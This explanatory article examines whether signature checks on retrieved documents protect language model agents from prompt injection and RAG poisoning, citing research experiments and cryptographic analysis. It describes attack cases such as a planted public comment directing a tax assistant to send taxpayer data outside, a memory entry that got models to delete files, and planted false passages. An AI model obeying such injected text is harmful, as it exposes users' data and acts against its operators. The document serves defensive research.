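# Does signature-gated retrieval defend language model agents against injected instructions?

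## What signature-gated retrieval is and what it is meant to stop

Signature-gated retrieval is a security rule for AI systems that look things up. Before a document, message or tool reaches a language model, ordinary software checks that it carries a valid digital signature and that the signing key is on a list of approved keys. If either check fails, the model never receives the item. The rule is meant to stop prompt injection, in which text gets a language model to follow instructions its operator or user did not give. The idea comes from code signing, in which an operating system checks who published a program before running it.

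The rule should block outsiders, meaning attackers who hold no approved key and cannot get an approved signer to sign for them. But hostile text can still pass the check if someone has stolen an approved signer's key, or if an approved signer passes on what strangers have written.

### Agents and the text they read

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a program that lets the model act. It passes the model's output to tools that search files, send email or change records, then feeds the results back to the model for its next step. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces an output. It usually includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the tool results so far.

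Many agents get their documents through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The operator builds a collection of documents, and software cuts it into passages. A search component finds the passages that best match a question and copies them into the model's context. The model then writes its answer from them. This makes answers more accurate, but *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) points out that anything the system can retrieve can influence the output.

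Suppose a US tax office runs an assistant of this kind. The assistant reads agency guidance, public comments on proposed rules, and email from taxpayers. It can look up a taxpayer's file and send replies. Someone submits a comment containing a sentence telling AI systems to send taxpayers' details to an outside address. Weeks later, a taxpayer asks about the rule, the search component selects the comment as relevant, and the sentence is added to the assistant's context beside the office's own instructions. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker writes something that the assistant will later read. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the assistant.

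Poisoning means planting passages in a collection so that a model will retrieve them. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), a design for government RAG systems, cites an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which five hostile texts in a collection of millions succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The planted text can also be invisible to readers. In a harmless demonstration, Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants an algebra quiz with five printed questions. Both also solved a sixth, which existed only in the text that software extracts from the PDF.

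### Why the model cannot sort it out

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text cannot run. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

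The old telephone network had the same flaw. It carried control tones on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how AT&T fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel.

Developers label the parts of a context as, for example, user input or tool output, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking more by how text sounds than by its label. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, writes the context as *S* ‖ *M* ‖ *T*, which stands for the system prompt, stored memory and tool output joined end to end. A claim of authority inside the memory or tool output is only more tokens, and the model has nothing outside the text to check it against. When Leong planted a casual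 request in an agent's memory to delete files, with a reason but no claim of authority, all ten hosted models in that test acted on it. Such failures largely disappeared when the system prompt expressly forbade deletion.

Newer models resist much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the rate was 2.0 percent after fifteen attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. These results weaken the case for a gate where little is at stake, but they measure the model's tendency to resist particular attacks. A signature gate checks content before the model reads it, so an unsigned comment fails the check however persuasive its wording.

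### How a signature works

The signer begins by generating two linked keys. The private key stays secret, and the public key goes to anyone who will need to check signatures. To sign a tax notice, the signer's software first runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the notice changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one. The software then computes the signature from the hash and the private key:

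σ = Sign(private key, H(notice))

The signature is sent with the notice. The recipient's software hashes the copy it received and runs Verify(public key, H(copy), σ), which returns yes or no. CISA's *Understanding Digital Signatures*, a plain-language guide from the US cybersecurity agency, describes this step as decrypting the sender's hash and comparing the two hashes. That description fits the older RSA method, while newer methods such as Ed25519 use different arithmetic for the same purpose. In both, a yes means that someone with the private key signed exactly this file.

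A signature can cover more than a document's text. In Patil's scheme, the signer signs *h* ‖ *s* ‖ *t*, where *h* is the hash of the document, *s* identifies its source and *t* is a timestamp. An attacker therefore cannot reuse a genuine signature with a different source or timestamp.

Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so a valid signature from an unknown key gives the gate no reason to trust a document. The gate therefore needs a list of approved signers. A short list can hold their public keys, but a longer one usually relies on certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a named party. The organisation that issues a certificate is called a certificate authority (CA). The US Government Publishing Office (GPO), which signs official federal PDFs, has compared this arrangement to a driver's licence. People trust the licence because a state transport department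 issued it and the state stands behind the department. GPO's Superintendent of Documents held a certificate from GeoTrust, which in turn depended on a root certificate from Adobe. A gate that accepted every certificate leading back to that root would admit far more parties than GPO, so the operator still has to specify which named signers to accept.

When a key leaks or a staff member leaves, the key or its certificate can be revoked, which means announcing that it must no longer be accepted. The gate can check for revocation by downloading a list of revoked certificates or querying an online service. Keyfactor's *What is Prompt Signing?*, a guide from a company that sells signing software, promotes verification that works entirely offline, but it also recommends checking revocation, which needs a network connection. For agents without a connection, the guide suggests packaging the revocation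 information with the software. If a key is stolen after that copy was made, the gate will keep accepting the key until someone updates the copy.

### Where the gate can stand

The earliest place to check signatures is the entrance to the collection. Patil's design checks each document there and blocks unsigned and forged ones before the search component can index them. Each document needs only one check, however often the assistant uses it. But because the check happens only on entry, it can't catch later edits to the stored copy or block a document whose signing key is found to be stolen after the document was admitted.

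A gate at retrieval checks text each time it is retrieved, just before it enters the context. *System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* (Tretyakov, 2026) describes one. The text arrives as a package with metadata and a signature, and a checkpoint verifies it against a store of trusted public keys before the model receives any of it. This can catch later edits and recent revocations. But it is awkward in RAG, which retrieves passages from files that publishers sign whole. GPO tells readers that the signature on its PDFs will not transfer to text copied out of them. To check passages at retrieval, an operator has to sign each one separately, or keep it linked to its signed original and compare the two again.

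The gate can also check signatures when an operator installs a tool or a skill (a packaged set of instructions for some task). The model reads a tool's written description to decide when and how to use it, so a hostile description is itself an injection. *Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution* (2026) proposes signed descriptions for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. M M (2026), in *Trusted Distribution and Authentication of AI Agent Artifacts*, adds a way to revoke and recall a tool after it has spread. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* describes the attack that such schemes try to prevent. An attacker who gains access to the place where an organisation stores its agents' descriptions can swap one for another, and a check on the running program won't detect the change. But a tool's signature doesn't cover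 what the tool later fetches, so the tax office's email reader can come from a trusted publisher and still deliver a stranger's message.

An operator can combine several of these positions and add other kinds of checks. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) argues generally for combining checks in RAG, because an attacker facing a single check has only that one to beat. It uses separate checks when documents enter, when the system retrieves them, and when the model writes its answer.

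### Permission to read and permission to command

People use the word "signing" for two policies. Under a reading policy, the agent receives only signed text. Under a command policy, unsigned text can still enter the context as information, but the agent may take orders only from signed text. Signature-gated retrieval is a reading policy. A Federal Register notice should inform the tax assistant's answers, but it should not direct the assistant to send email.

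A model that cannot reliably separate information from orders will not reliably apply this distinction either. Once a signed notice is in the context, the model may follow an instruction inside it even if the operator never meant the signature to authorize it. A command policy has the opposite problem because it leaves unsigned text in the context and relies on the model to ignore any orders there, unless software outside the model limits what the model can do.

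The earliest of these proposals, *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024), is a command policy that uses no cryptography, despite its name. Suo replaced the word "delete" in an authorised user's request with a secret nonsense string and set up two models to treat only that string as a real deletion command. None of the attackers' plain-language deletion requests worked. One of the models, which Suo had fine-tuned, carried out the user's own commands correctly between 73 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the type of phrasing. The test covered a single command, and the attackers did not know the string. The string is closer to a password than to a signature, because anyone who sees it can put it in any message, whereas a digital signature is valid only for the text its owner signed.

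Commercial prompt signing uses real signatures, also for commands. In Keyfactor's version, an authorised person writes a directive and a central service signs it. The receiving system checks the signature, the certificate chain and the age of the timestamp before passing the directive to the agent. Without the age check, an attacker could capture a signed payment order and send it again. Encryption Consulting, another vendor, describes much the same process. Keyfactor states in its guidance that signing does not cover content the agent reads after launch, such as retrieved documents and tool results. A tax office that bought this product could be confident that nobody had altered the assistant's standing instructions, but the hostile public comment would still reach the model.

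The "authenticated prompts" in *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a security framework with contributors from several large technology companies, are harder to classify. The framework computes a hash of each input's origin, content and metadata, attaches it as a tag, and lets the operator reject inputs whose hashes no longer match. This protects inputs from alteration after tagging but does not establish that the operator trusts their author. In the framework's own email example, the batch of messages containing the injection is also tagged, and the model catches the attack because of a separate instruction to distrust external content. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) uses the same term for prompts that carry a verifiable record of their ancestry, which its system uses to limit what an agent may do.

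Tretyakov's checkpoint and the entrance check in Patil's design are the closest to signature-gated retrieval proper, since both decide what the model may read.

### What the tax office's gate would admit

Suppose the office puts GPO's key and its own on the approved list and applies the rule strictly.

| Input | Signature it carries | Result at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Register notice, as GPO's PDF | GPO's, over the whole file | Admitted |
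| Tax publication, as a PDF | GPO's or the office's own, if someone has signed it | Signed copies admitted |
| Guidance on an ordinary web page | None over the text | Rejected |
| Public comment | None from an approved signer | Rejected |
| Taxpayer's email | At most one from the sender's mail domain | Rejected |

Some official documents in the collection already carry signatures. GPO was signing the Federal Register year by year in 2009, according to its *Additional FDsys Collections Digitally Signed*, and it also offers to sign other agencies' PDFs (*Digital Content Solutions*). Guidance on web pages is harder to verify, because a secure web connection authenticates the server that sent the page but leaves no signature on the text for a later check. Patil's design admits such material with a lower trust score and sets a minimum score for sensitive questions. Public comments score 0.3 and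 financial questions require 0.6, so a comment could be in the collection but excluded from an answer about someone's taxes.

The strict rule causes the most trouble with email. Mail systems can already sign outgoing messages on behalf of the sending domain, and DigiCert's *The New Trust Architecture for AI* presents this as a model for agents. But approving a large mail provider's key would admit mail from anyone with an account there, including the attacker. If the office rejects the mail instead, its assistant cannot read what taxpayers write to it. The office could sign each message as it arrives, but the gate would then pass a stranger's words under the office's signature. Text like this, written by third parties and passed on by an approved source, is carried text. Public comments also become carried text if the office publishes them in a signed file.

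## What a valid signature proves, and what the security proofs assume

When the tax office's gate admits a Federal Register notice, the valid signature shows that someone used GPO's private key to sign exactly that file. Any further conclusion, such as that the notice is correct or still in force, depends on an assumption that the signature check does not test.

### What unforgeability rules out

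Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme through an imaginary contest. An attacker receives the signer's public key and may ask the signer to sign any messages the attacker chooses. To win, the attacker must then produce a message m′ and a signature σ′ such that

Verify(public key, m′, σ′) = yes, and the signer never signed m′.

The scheme is unforgeable if nobody with a realistic amount of computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. This property is called existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack (EUF-CMA).

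A signature is genuine even when an attacker has persuaded the signer to sign a hostile message, so it does not count as a forgery in the security proofs. If the tax office signed every email it received, strangers could get its signature on any text, and the signature scheme would still be unforgeable.

An unforgeable signature also does not prove who wrote the text. GPO signs notices that other agencies drafted, and one signature over a file of public comments covers sentences by hundreds of people. A signature may also cover text that no person has seen. If a teacher had signed the PDF in Howard's algebra demonstration, the signature would have covered the invisible question too. Patil's design partly addresses this problem by removing hidden text layers and invisible characters before computing the hash.

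A valid signature also doesn't prove that the key's owner approved the document. In *Ten Risks of PKI*, Ellison and Schneier (2000) criticised how vendors were selling public-key infrastructure, the system of keys, certificates and certificate authorities. They pointed out that most people keep their private key on an ordinary computer, where a malicious program can use it. A smart card may keep the key from being copied, but an infected computer can still send the card a different document from the one the owner approved. The computer that checks signatures holds no secrets, but an attacker who can add a key to its approved list doesn't need to forge a signature.

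### Saying something and having authority over it

A formal logic from 1990 helps to separate these conclusions. Burrows, Abadi and Needham, in *A Logic of Authentication*, wanted to find errors in the protocols by which computers prove their identity to each other. Their logic distinguishes "Q said X", which means that Q at some time sent a message including X, from "Q controls X", which means that Q is an authority on X and others should trust Q about it. Three rules lead from a signed message to a belief. In each, P is the party reading the message:

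1. If P believes that K is Q's public key, and P sees X signed with the matching private key, then P may believe that Q said X.
2. If P also believes that X is fresh, then P may believe that Q still believes X.
3. If P also believes that Q controls X, then P may believe X.

A signature check applies only the first rule. The second requires the message to be fresh, which in the logic means that nobody sent it before the current exchange began. That would exclude nearly every document in a collection. In practice, the equivalent check is whether a later document has replaced this one. A tax notice from 2019, for example, still has a valid signature in 2026, although the amounts in it have changed.

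The third rule requires someone to decide what each signer is an authority on. GPO is an authority on what the Federal Register printed, but not on tax law. A reader who trusts a deduction amount in a GPO file therefore relies on GPO's authority over whether the tax agency issued the text, and on the tax agency's authority over the amount. Neither authority extends to what the assistant does with its email tool.

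A gate can misread a signed file that carries other people's text before any question of authority arises. Burrows and colleagues assume that a party believes whatever it says when it says it, so they let an analyst translate a real message into a statement X only if the recipient can infer that the sender believed X. When GPO signs a volume of public comments, it believes that people submitted them but has no view on their contents. The correct translation of each comment is therefore "a member of the public wrote this", and a gate that treats the whole file as GPO's own statements has mistranslated it.

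Ellison and Schneier listed the same problem as the first risk for buyers of certificates: "Who do we trust, and for what?" They explained that in the cryptographic literature, calling a certificate authority trusted means only that it looks after its own private keys well. That does not mean a buyer should rely on its certificate for a million-dollar purchase order. They also asked whether the authorities knew what they were certifying. A web server's certificate contained a company name and an internet address, but none of the certificate authorities in the popular browsers assigned either one.

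A signature gate therefore needs more than a plain list of approved keys. The tax office could list each key with the subjects its owner may speak on, and have the gate reject a validly signed document on any other subject. The compromised signer could still lie within its own subject. Burrows and colleagues deliberately left that case out of their logic, which does not deal with untrustworthy parties, leaked secrets or weak encryption.

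### A theorem about partly signed collections

Few offices could sign everything their assistant reads, so it matters how much a partly signed collection helps. Patil offers a theorem on this. Let *p* be the share of documents in the collection that have valid signatures, and let the attacker be an outsider who can submit documents. Writing ASR for attack success rate, Theorem 1 states:

ASR with the gate ≤ (1 − *p*) × ASR without it

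If an attack on the undefended system works 90 percent of the time and the office has signed 80 percent of its collection, the theorem limits the attack's success rate to 0.2 × 90, or 18 percent. With 99 percent signed, the limit falls to 0.9 percent. An administrator could reasonably conclude that signing most of the collection removes most of the risk.

In Patil's proof, the gate rejects every document the outsider submits because Ed25519 signatures are unforgeable. The collection then consists of signed documents and older unsigned ones. The attacker can plant poison only among the unsigned ones, which make up 1 − *p* of the total, so Patil concludes that the attack's success falls by that factor.

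An attacker who controls even a little unsigned text can write it to match whichever question they like, because a search component ranks passages by how well they match the question. Signing 80 percent of the documents therefore does not necessarily protect about 80 percent of the questions. It would if each question drew on a single document and the attacker could spoil an answer only by altering that document.

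Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, showed that an attacker can make a model give a false answer by planting a few texts in the collection it searches. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook" for the name of OpenAI's chief executive, then plants texts that the search component will retrieve and that will lead the model to give that answer. In the harder version of the test, the attacker could not see the collection or try out the search component or the model. Five planted texts per question still produced the false answer for 97 percent of the target questions, in a collection with 2,681,468 clean texts.

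Suppose publishers had signed some or all of those clean texts, and the five planted ones were unsigned. The attack would work as before, because signing does not change how well a passage matches a question, but the theorem gives very different figures.

| Signed share of the collection | Theorem's limit on success | Expected success with the five planted texts present |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 97% |
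| 90% | 9.7% | 97% |
| 99% | 0.97% | 97% |
| All but the five planted texts | 0.00018% | 97% |
| 100% | 0% | 0%, because the planted texts cannot be there |

In the fourth row the theorem is wrong by a factor of more than 500,000. It can also overestimate how often outsiders succeed. If the gate rejects every new unsigned document, and the old unsigned ones are clean and nobody can edit them, outsiders never succeed, even when the office has signed only half its collection. Their success depends on whether they can get any text into the unsigned part, which is easy when that part copies pages that the public can edit. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's documents.

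A sounder limit uses the first of their two conditions. Let *r* be the share of targeted questions for which the system retrieves at least one text the attacker controls. A planted text that never reaches the model cannot change its answer, so

ASR ≤ *r*

and an operator can estimate *r* by testing, whereas *p* reveals almost nothing about it.

Signed documents offer some protection when they concern the same question as a planted text. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), *PoisonedRAG*'s method works only when the retrieved passages include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. Several signed notices about a filing deadline might therefore counteract a planted text about that deadline, but signed notices about other subjects would make no difference, however many there were.

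Patil's system also multiplies each document's match score by a trust score, which could give more protection than the theorem suggests. The trust score is 0.8 for an agency publication and 0.1 for unsigned material of unknown origin. A planted text with a nearly perfect match of 0.9 would therefore score 0.09, below the 0.16 of an agency publication with a poor match of 0.2. This might push planted texts out of the results altogether. But Patil notes that the theorem does not rely on this weighting, whose protection is unproven and depends on the trust scores an operator chooses.

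### The fully signed collection

The theorem gives real security only when *p* = 1. If every document has a valid signature from an approved key, and the gate checks them all, an outsider cannot place text in the collection. Patil states this as a corollary. It holds whether attackers submit unsigned documents or attach false signatures, and it does not depend on how the model behaves.

The security proofs depend on public-key signatures, but Patil's prototype replaces Ed25519 with HMAC, in which the signer and the checker share one secret key. Anyone who can check an HMAC tag can also create one, so an attacker who broke into the gate could sign documents. With Ed25519, the gate holds only public keys, which can't be used to sign.

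The corollary also excludes anyone with an approved key. For that case Patil gives a separate formula. Let *D* be the chance that some check on the content catches the bad document, and *F* the chance that investigators can later trace it to its source:

Defence = *D* + (1 − *D*) × *F*

If the content check catches 60 percent of bad documents and investigators can trace 90 percent of the rest, the formula gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 96 percent. That total combines documents caught with documents that can be traced, so it is misleading as a rate of prevention. In this example, 40 percent of the bad documents still reach the assistant, and a taxpayer who has already filed using a false figure gains little when an investigator learns whose key signed the document. Tracing does let the office revoke the key and find the signer's other documents. In Patil's experiment, the signature check alone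 did not reduce attacks by insiders with valid keys.

Two further theorems in the paper prove that trust labels never become more favourable as text moves through the system. When the system combines passages, the result may be no more trusted than the least trusted passage, so an answer drawing on a Federal Register notice (1.0) and a public comment (0.3) can score at most 0.3. The theorems don't establish that the original labels were right, so a false notice signed with a stolen Federal Register key enters with a score of 1.0 and keeps it.

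### Many signers

The longer the approved list, the more likely it is that some signer on it has been compromised. As an illustration, take 50 signers, each with a 1 percent chance of compromise in a given year, and assume that these events are independent. The chance that all 50 stay safe is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, so the chance of at least one compromise is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39 percent. With 10 signers it is under 10 percent, and with 200 it is about 87 percent. Fifty signers over five years give about 92 percent. One is enough for the attacker if the gate accepts any approved key on any subject.

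The 1 percent is an assumption, although thieves have stolen signing keys from real companies. Ellison and Schneier argued that a vendor should work out such a figure for each key. They proposed that a key has a "theft lifetime", which depends on how well its owner protects it, how exposed it is and how attractive it is to thieves. They suspected that many vendors used one year because others did.

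Independence is doubtful because several agencies may use the same signing service, buy the same hardware or run the same flawed software. In the extreme case, one fault exposes all 50 signers at once. The yearly chance of any compromise would then be only 1 percent, but a compromise would leave the office with no safe signer. The average number of compromised signers per year is one half whether the failures are independent or all come from one fault. Without assuming anything about how the failures are related, one can say only that the chance of at least one in a year lies between 1 and 50 percent.

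If the gate required two of the 50 signers to sign every document, an attacker would need two compromised signers. The yearly chance of that is about 9 percent if compromises are independent. The requirement protects less when both signatures come from the same signing service, because the attacker may need to break into only that service.

### Whether a compromised signer's order is an injection

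Researchers disagree about what counts as indirect prompt injection, and the choice of definition affects how successful a signature gate appears. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, object to definitions that treat every instruction in outside material as suspect. A cook who asks an agent to follow a recipe wants it to obey "bake at 350°F", even though a stranger wrote those words. They define an indirect injection as an event that meets two conditions:

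- at least one source of the instruction that caused the action is unauthenticated, and
- the action does not serve the user's task.

The recipe meets only the first condition. An email that gets a summarising agent to send customer data to a stranger meets both.

Suppose an attacker steals the key of a signer the tax office has approved and signs a document ordering the assistant to send out taxpayers' files. If the office counts approved signers as authenticated sources, the order does not meet the first condition, so it is not an indirect injection by this definition. But it is one under the usual definition, because the model has followed an instruction that neither its operator nor its user gave.

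Siu and colleagues would still classify the incident as a breach, but of a different kind. Their wider test of whether an action is secure requires, among other things, that the action serve the user's task, and sending out the files fails that test whoever signed the order. They also put compromised tools in their own category. If a shopping agent places a legitimate order and the tool redirects it to the attacker's address, they call this malicious tool exploitation, because the attacker controls the tool's behaviour instead of the text.

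The definition gives a different result for carried text than for a stolen key. It considers all of an instruction's sources, and one unauthenticated source is enough to make the instruction an injection if the assistant obeys it. A hostile public comment in a GPO-signed volume meets this test because it comes from the commenter as well as from GPO. But the signature identifies only GPO. To apply the definition, software would need a record of who wrote each passage and a way to determine which passage caused the model to act. Siu and colleagues describe the second requirement as an open research problem.

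The operator can avoid much of the difficulty by approving a source for reading without also authorizing it to give the assistant instructions. In the framework, logged-in users and system processes are authenticated sources, and outside files are unauthenticated. On that reading, GPO's signed notices are still outside files that the assistant may read, and an off-task instruction in one of them is an injection even when GPO's signature is valid.

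Instructions that do serve the task are harder to classify, and the framework treats them inconsistently. In one example, an instruction on a recipe page specifies which of the user's payment cards a shopping agent should use. Siu and colleagues call this a violation because the choice of card came from an unauthenticated source, even though paying serves the task. But their formal test requires every action to serve the task, and separately requires that either the instruction's source be authenticated or the action serve the task. Any action that meets the first requirement also meets the second, so authentication never changes the result. The test would therefore allow the card instruction that they call a violation. It would also allow an answer based on a false tax figure from a compromised signer, because looking up the figure is what the user asked for.

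A test that counts only instructions from unauthenticated sources as injections could report zero injections for a gate that passed every instruction signed with a stolen key. *PoisonedRAG* describes a related attack in which the planted texts contain false claims and need no instructions. A gate has to stop both injected instructions and false claims, and evidence that it stops one does not show that it stops the other.

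### When forging becomes possible

So far the argument has assumed that signatures can't be forged. For the schemes in common use, cryptographers have proved this only conditionally. They have shown that anyone who could forge a signature could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible, or find two different files with the same hash. If someone discovers a fast way to do either, the proof will still be correct, but the signatures will no longer be reliable.

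Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, spread by posing as a Windows update, using a certificate that made it look like Microsoft's own software. The attackers forged the certificate without stealing Microsoft's signing key. One of the company's licensing services still signed certificates using MD5, an old hash function, although researchers had published pairs of different files with the same MD5 hash in 2004. The attackers obtained a genuine certificate with the same MD5 hash as one they had made themselves, so Microsoft's signature was valid for both. A gate that accepted MD5 would have approved the forgery, so an operator needs a list of approved algorithms as well as approved keys.

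HAWK, a newer signature scheme, was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that quantum computers could not forge. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack on it that two years of expert review had missed, and that one of Anthropic's models found in 60 hours of work with a researcher. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys in bits, so breaking a key with 128 bits of strength would take 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic described the attack, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026). No deployed gate was affected.

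At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattices, including a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA, a current US standard for quantum-resistant signatures. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that breaking ML-DSA with the new attack would take vastly more computation than with the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. The group expects the attack to improve but does not know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. On December 3, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

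The more pressing warning concerned older cryptography. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods. In a joint statement that day, NSA and two other US agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told reporters the discovery was valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice research. He would not name the algorithms.

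Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the discovery helps anyone forge signatures. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the discovery affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. That would include Ed25519, the signature scheme Patil's theorem relies on. Quantum computers would threaten RSA and elliptic curves in any case, and *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out which signature standards are vulnerable and what should replace them.

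A forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts the algorithm, so an operator who retires the algorithm before it is broken is safe from later forgeries. Encrypted communications lack this protection, because spies can record messages today and read them once they can break the encryption. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends building systems in which operators can replace schemes quickly, and it encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. A gate that combines two schemes has to require both signatures. If it accepts either an Ed25519 signature or an ML-DSA one, an attacker needs to break only the weaker of the two.

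If the tax office stops accepting the older algorithms, its assistant loses access to every file that GPO signed with them until someone signs those files again. If the office keeps accepting the algorithms after they are broken, a forger can backdate a fake notice to 2015 and give it a valid signature and a matching timestamp. The office can prepare by verifying its archive now and storing a hash of each genuine file, using a hash function that is still sound. After a break, the gate would admit an old file only if its hash was already on record.

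## Experiments on signed documents and signed tools

In 2026 several groups of researchers built systems that check signatures and attacked them, some as outsiders and some with a valid key.

### Attackers without a key

Patil tested the design for government RAG systems on 500 passages from Natural Questions, a benchmark that pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia passages. The test used 200 questions and 63 attack documents covering five kinds of attacker. Patil compared no defence, the signing layer alone, and the full system, which also checks new documents against trusted ones.

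| Attacker | Attack documents | Success with no defence | Success against signing alone | Success against the full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with unsigned documents | 15 | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Outsider with forged signatures | 10 | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attacker who hides text in a document | 8 | 8.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 10 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Key-holder who adapts to the defence | 20 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |

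The signing layer stopped every outside attacker, as the proof for a fully signed collection predicts. The prototype simulated its signatures with shared secret keys, so this result is evidence that the program correctly rejects bad tags, but not new evidence about the cryptography. Zero successful attacks in 200 questions is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 1.9 percent.

The third row overstates the effect of signatures. Patil's list of attackers describes the documents with hidden text as having valid provenance, so a signature check would have passed them. The step that removes invisible text stops them, and it also blocks any document that is more than 20 percent invisible text.

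The attacks were also weak even with no defence. They succeeded 8 to 13 percent of the time, whereas Zou and colleagues reached 97 percent. This is probably because Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each question they targeted, while Patil's insider had ten documents for a set of 200 questions. Most of those questions probably had no hostile text written for them.

*SMSR* (2026) reports a harder test of the same idea, in which attackers plant entries in the memory an agent keeps between sessions. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 93 to 100 percent of trials. With a filter for suspicious content, they still succeeded in 87 to 100 percent. A signature check on each new entry reduced the success rate to zero for every unsigned attack, with at least 450 trials per configuration. One of these attacks planted fluent text in the style of a company policy that contained none of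 the filter's forbidden words. It got past the filter in every trial, but the signature check always blocked it.

### Old files with valid signatures

An attacker without any key can still exploit outdated files whose signatures remain valid. In a rollback attack, someone delivers an old but genuine version of a file in place of the current one, as could happen with the 2019 tax notice. In a replay attack, someone resends a genuine item that the recipient has already accepted. Replay is more dangerous with commands than with documents, because an assistant may make the same payment twice if it receives the order twice, while reading a notice twice does no harm.

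In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested both attacks on an assistant that ran entirely on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, with no network access. A device like this receives new knowledge in packs, each containing passages, a search index and a manifest that lists the hashes of the pack's files. The publisher signs the manifest. Both researchers work for securagen.ai, which develops commercial software in this area. They have released their code and data.

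They tested two versions of the checking software on nine hostile packs. The basic version checked the signature and the file hashes. The fuller version also checked the pack's version number, expiry date, key status and compatibility with the device.

| Hostile pack | Signature and hashes only | Fuller check |
|---|---|---|
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| A passage changed after signing | Rejected | Rejected |
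| Search index taken from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Older pack (rollback) | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again (replay) | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack built for a different search model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected |

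The basic check stopped the three packs that someone had altered or signed with an unknown key, and accepted the other six. To block rollback and replay, the publisher gives each pack a sequence number and the device remembers the number of the pack it last installed. The device accepts a pack only if

number of the new pack > number of the installed pack

The last row of the table comes from a mistake the researchers made. Their first version of the fuller check tried the signature against every trusted key, then looked up whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked. It did not require the key that matched the signature to be the one named in the manifest, so a pack signed with a revoked key could pass if its manifest named the current key. The researchers found the error in review, corrected it and repeated all the tests. An operator who writes a gate from scratch could easily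 make the same mistake and would not notice it in normal use.

Sequence numbers work only if an attacker cannot reset the device's record of the last one. The researchers assumed this but did not test it. To detect that someone is withholding newer packs, the device also needs expiry dates and a clock it can trust. The tax office receives notices one at a time instead of in numbered packs, so its gate would also need a record of which notice replaces which.

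The usual protection against replaying a command is a number that works only once. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on payments by agents, describes a scheme that ties each signed payment authorization to such a number, so a second copy fails. The scheme's designers called injected text an "open challenge" outside its scope. If hostile text on a shop's page led an agent to make the wrong purchase, the agent could still request a fresh number and pay.

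### Approved signers who publish false text

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also built a tenth hostile pack that was new, unexpired, compatible and signed with the publisher's current key. They chose 30 questions that their assistant, which used a 3-billion-parameter model, had answered correctly. For each question, they wrote five short passages stating a wrong answer and added these 150 passages to the 950 already in the pack.

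Both versions of the checking software accepted the update. The assistant answered all 30 questions correctly before the update and none correctly afterwards. It gave the attacker's answer to 14, declined to answer 15, and gave a different answer to the remaining one.

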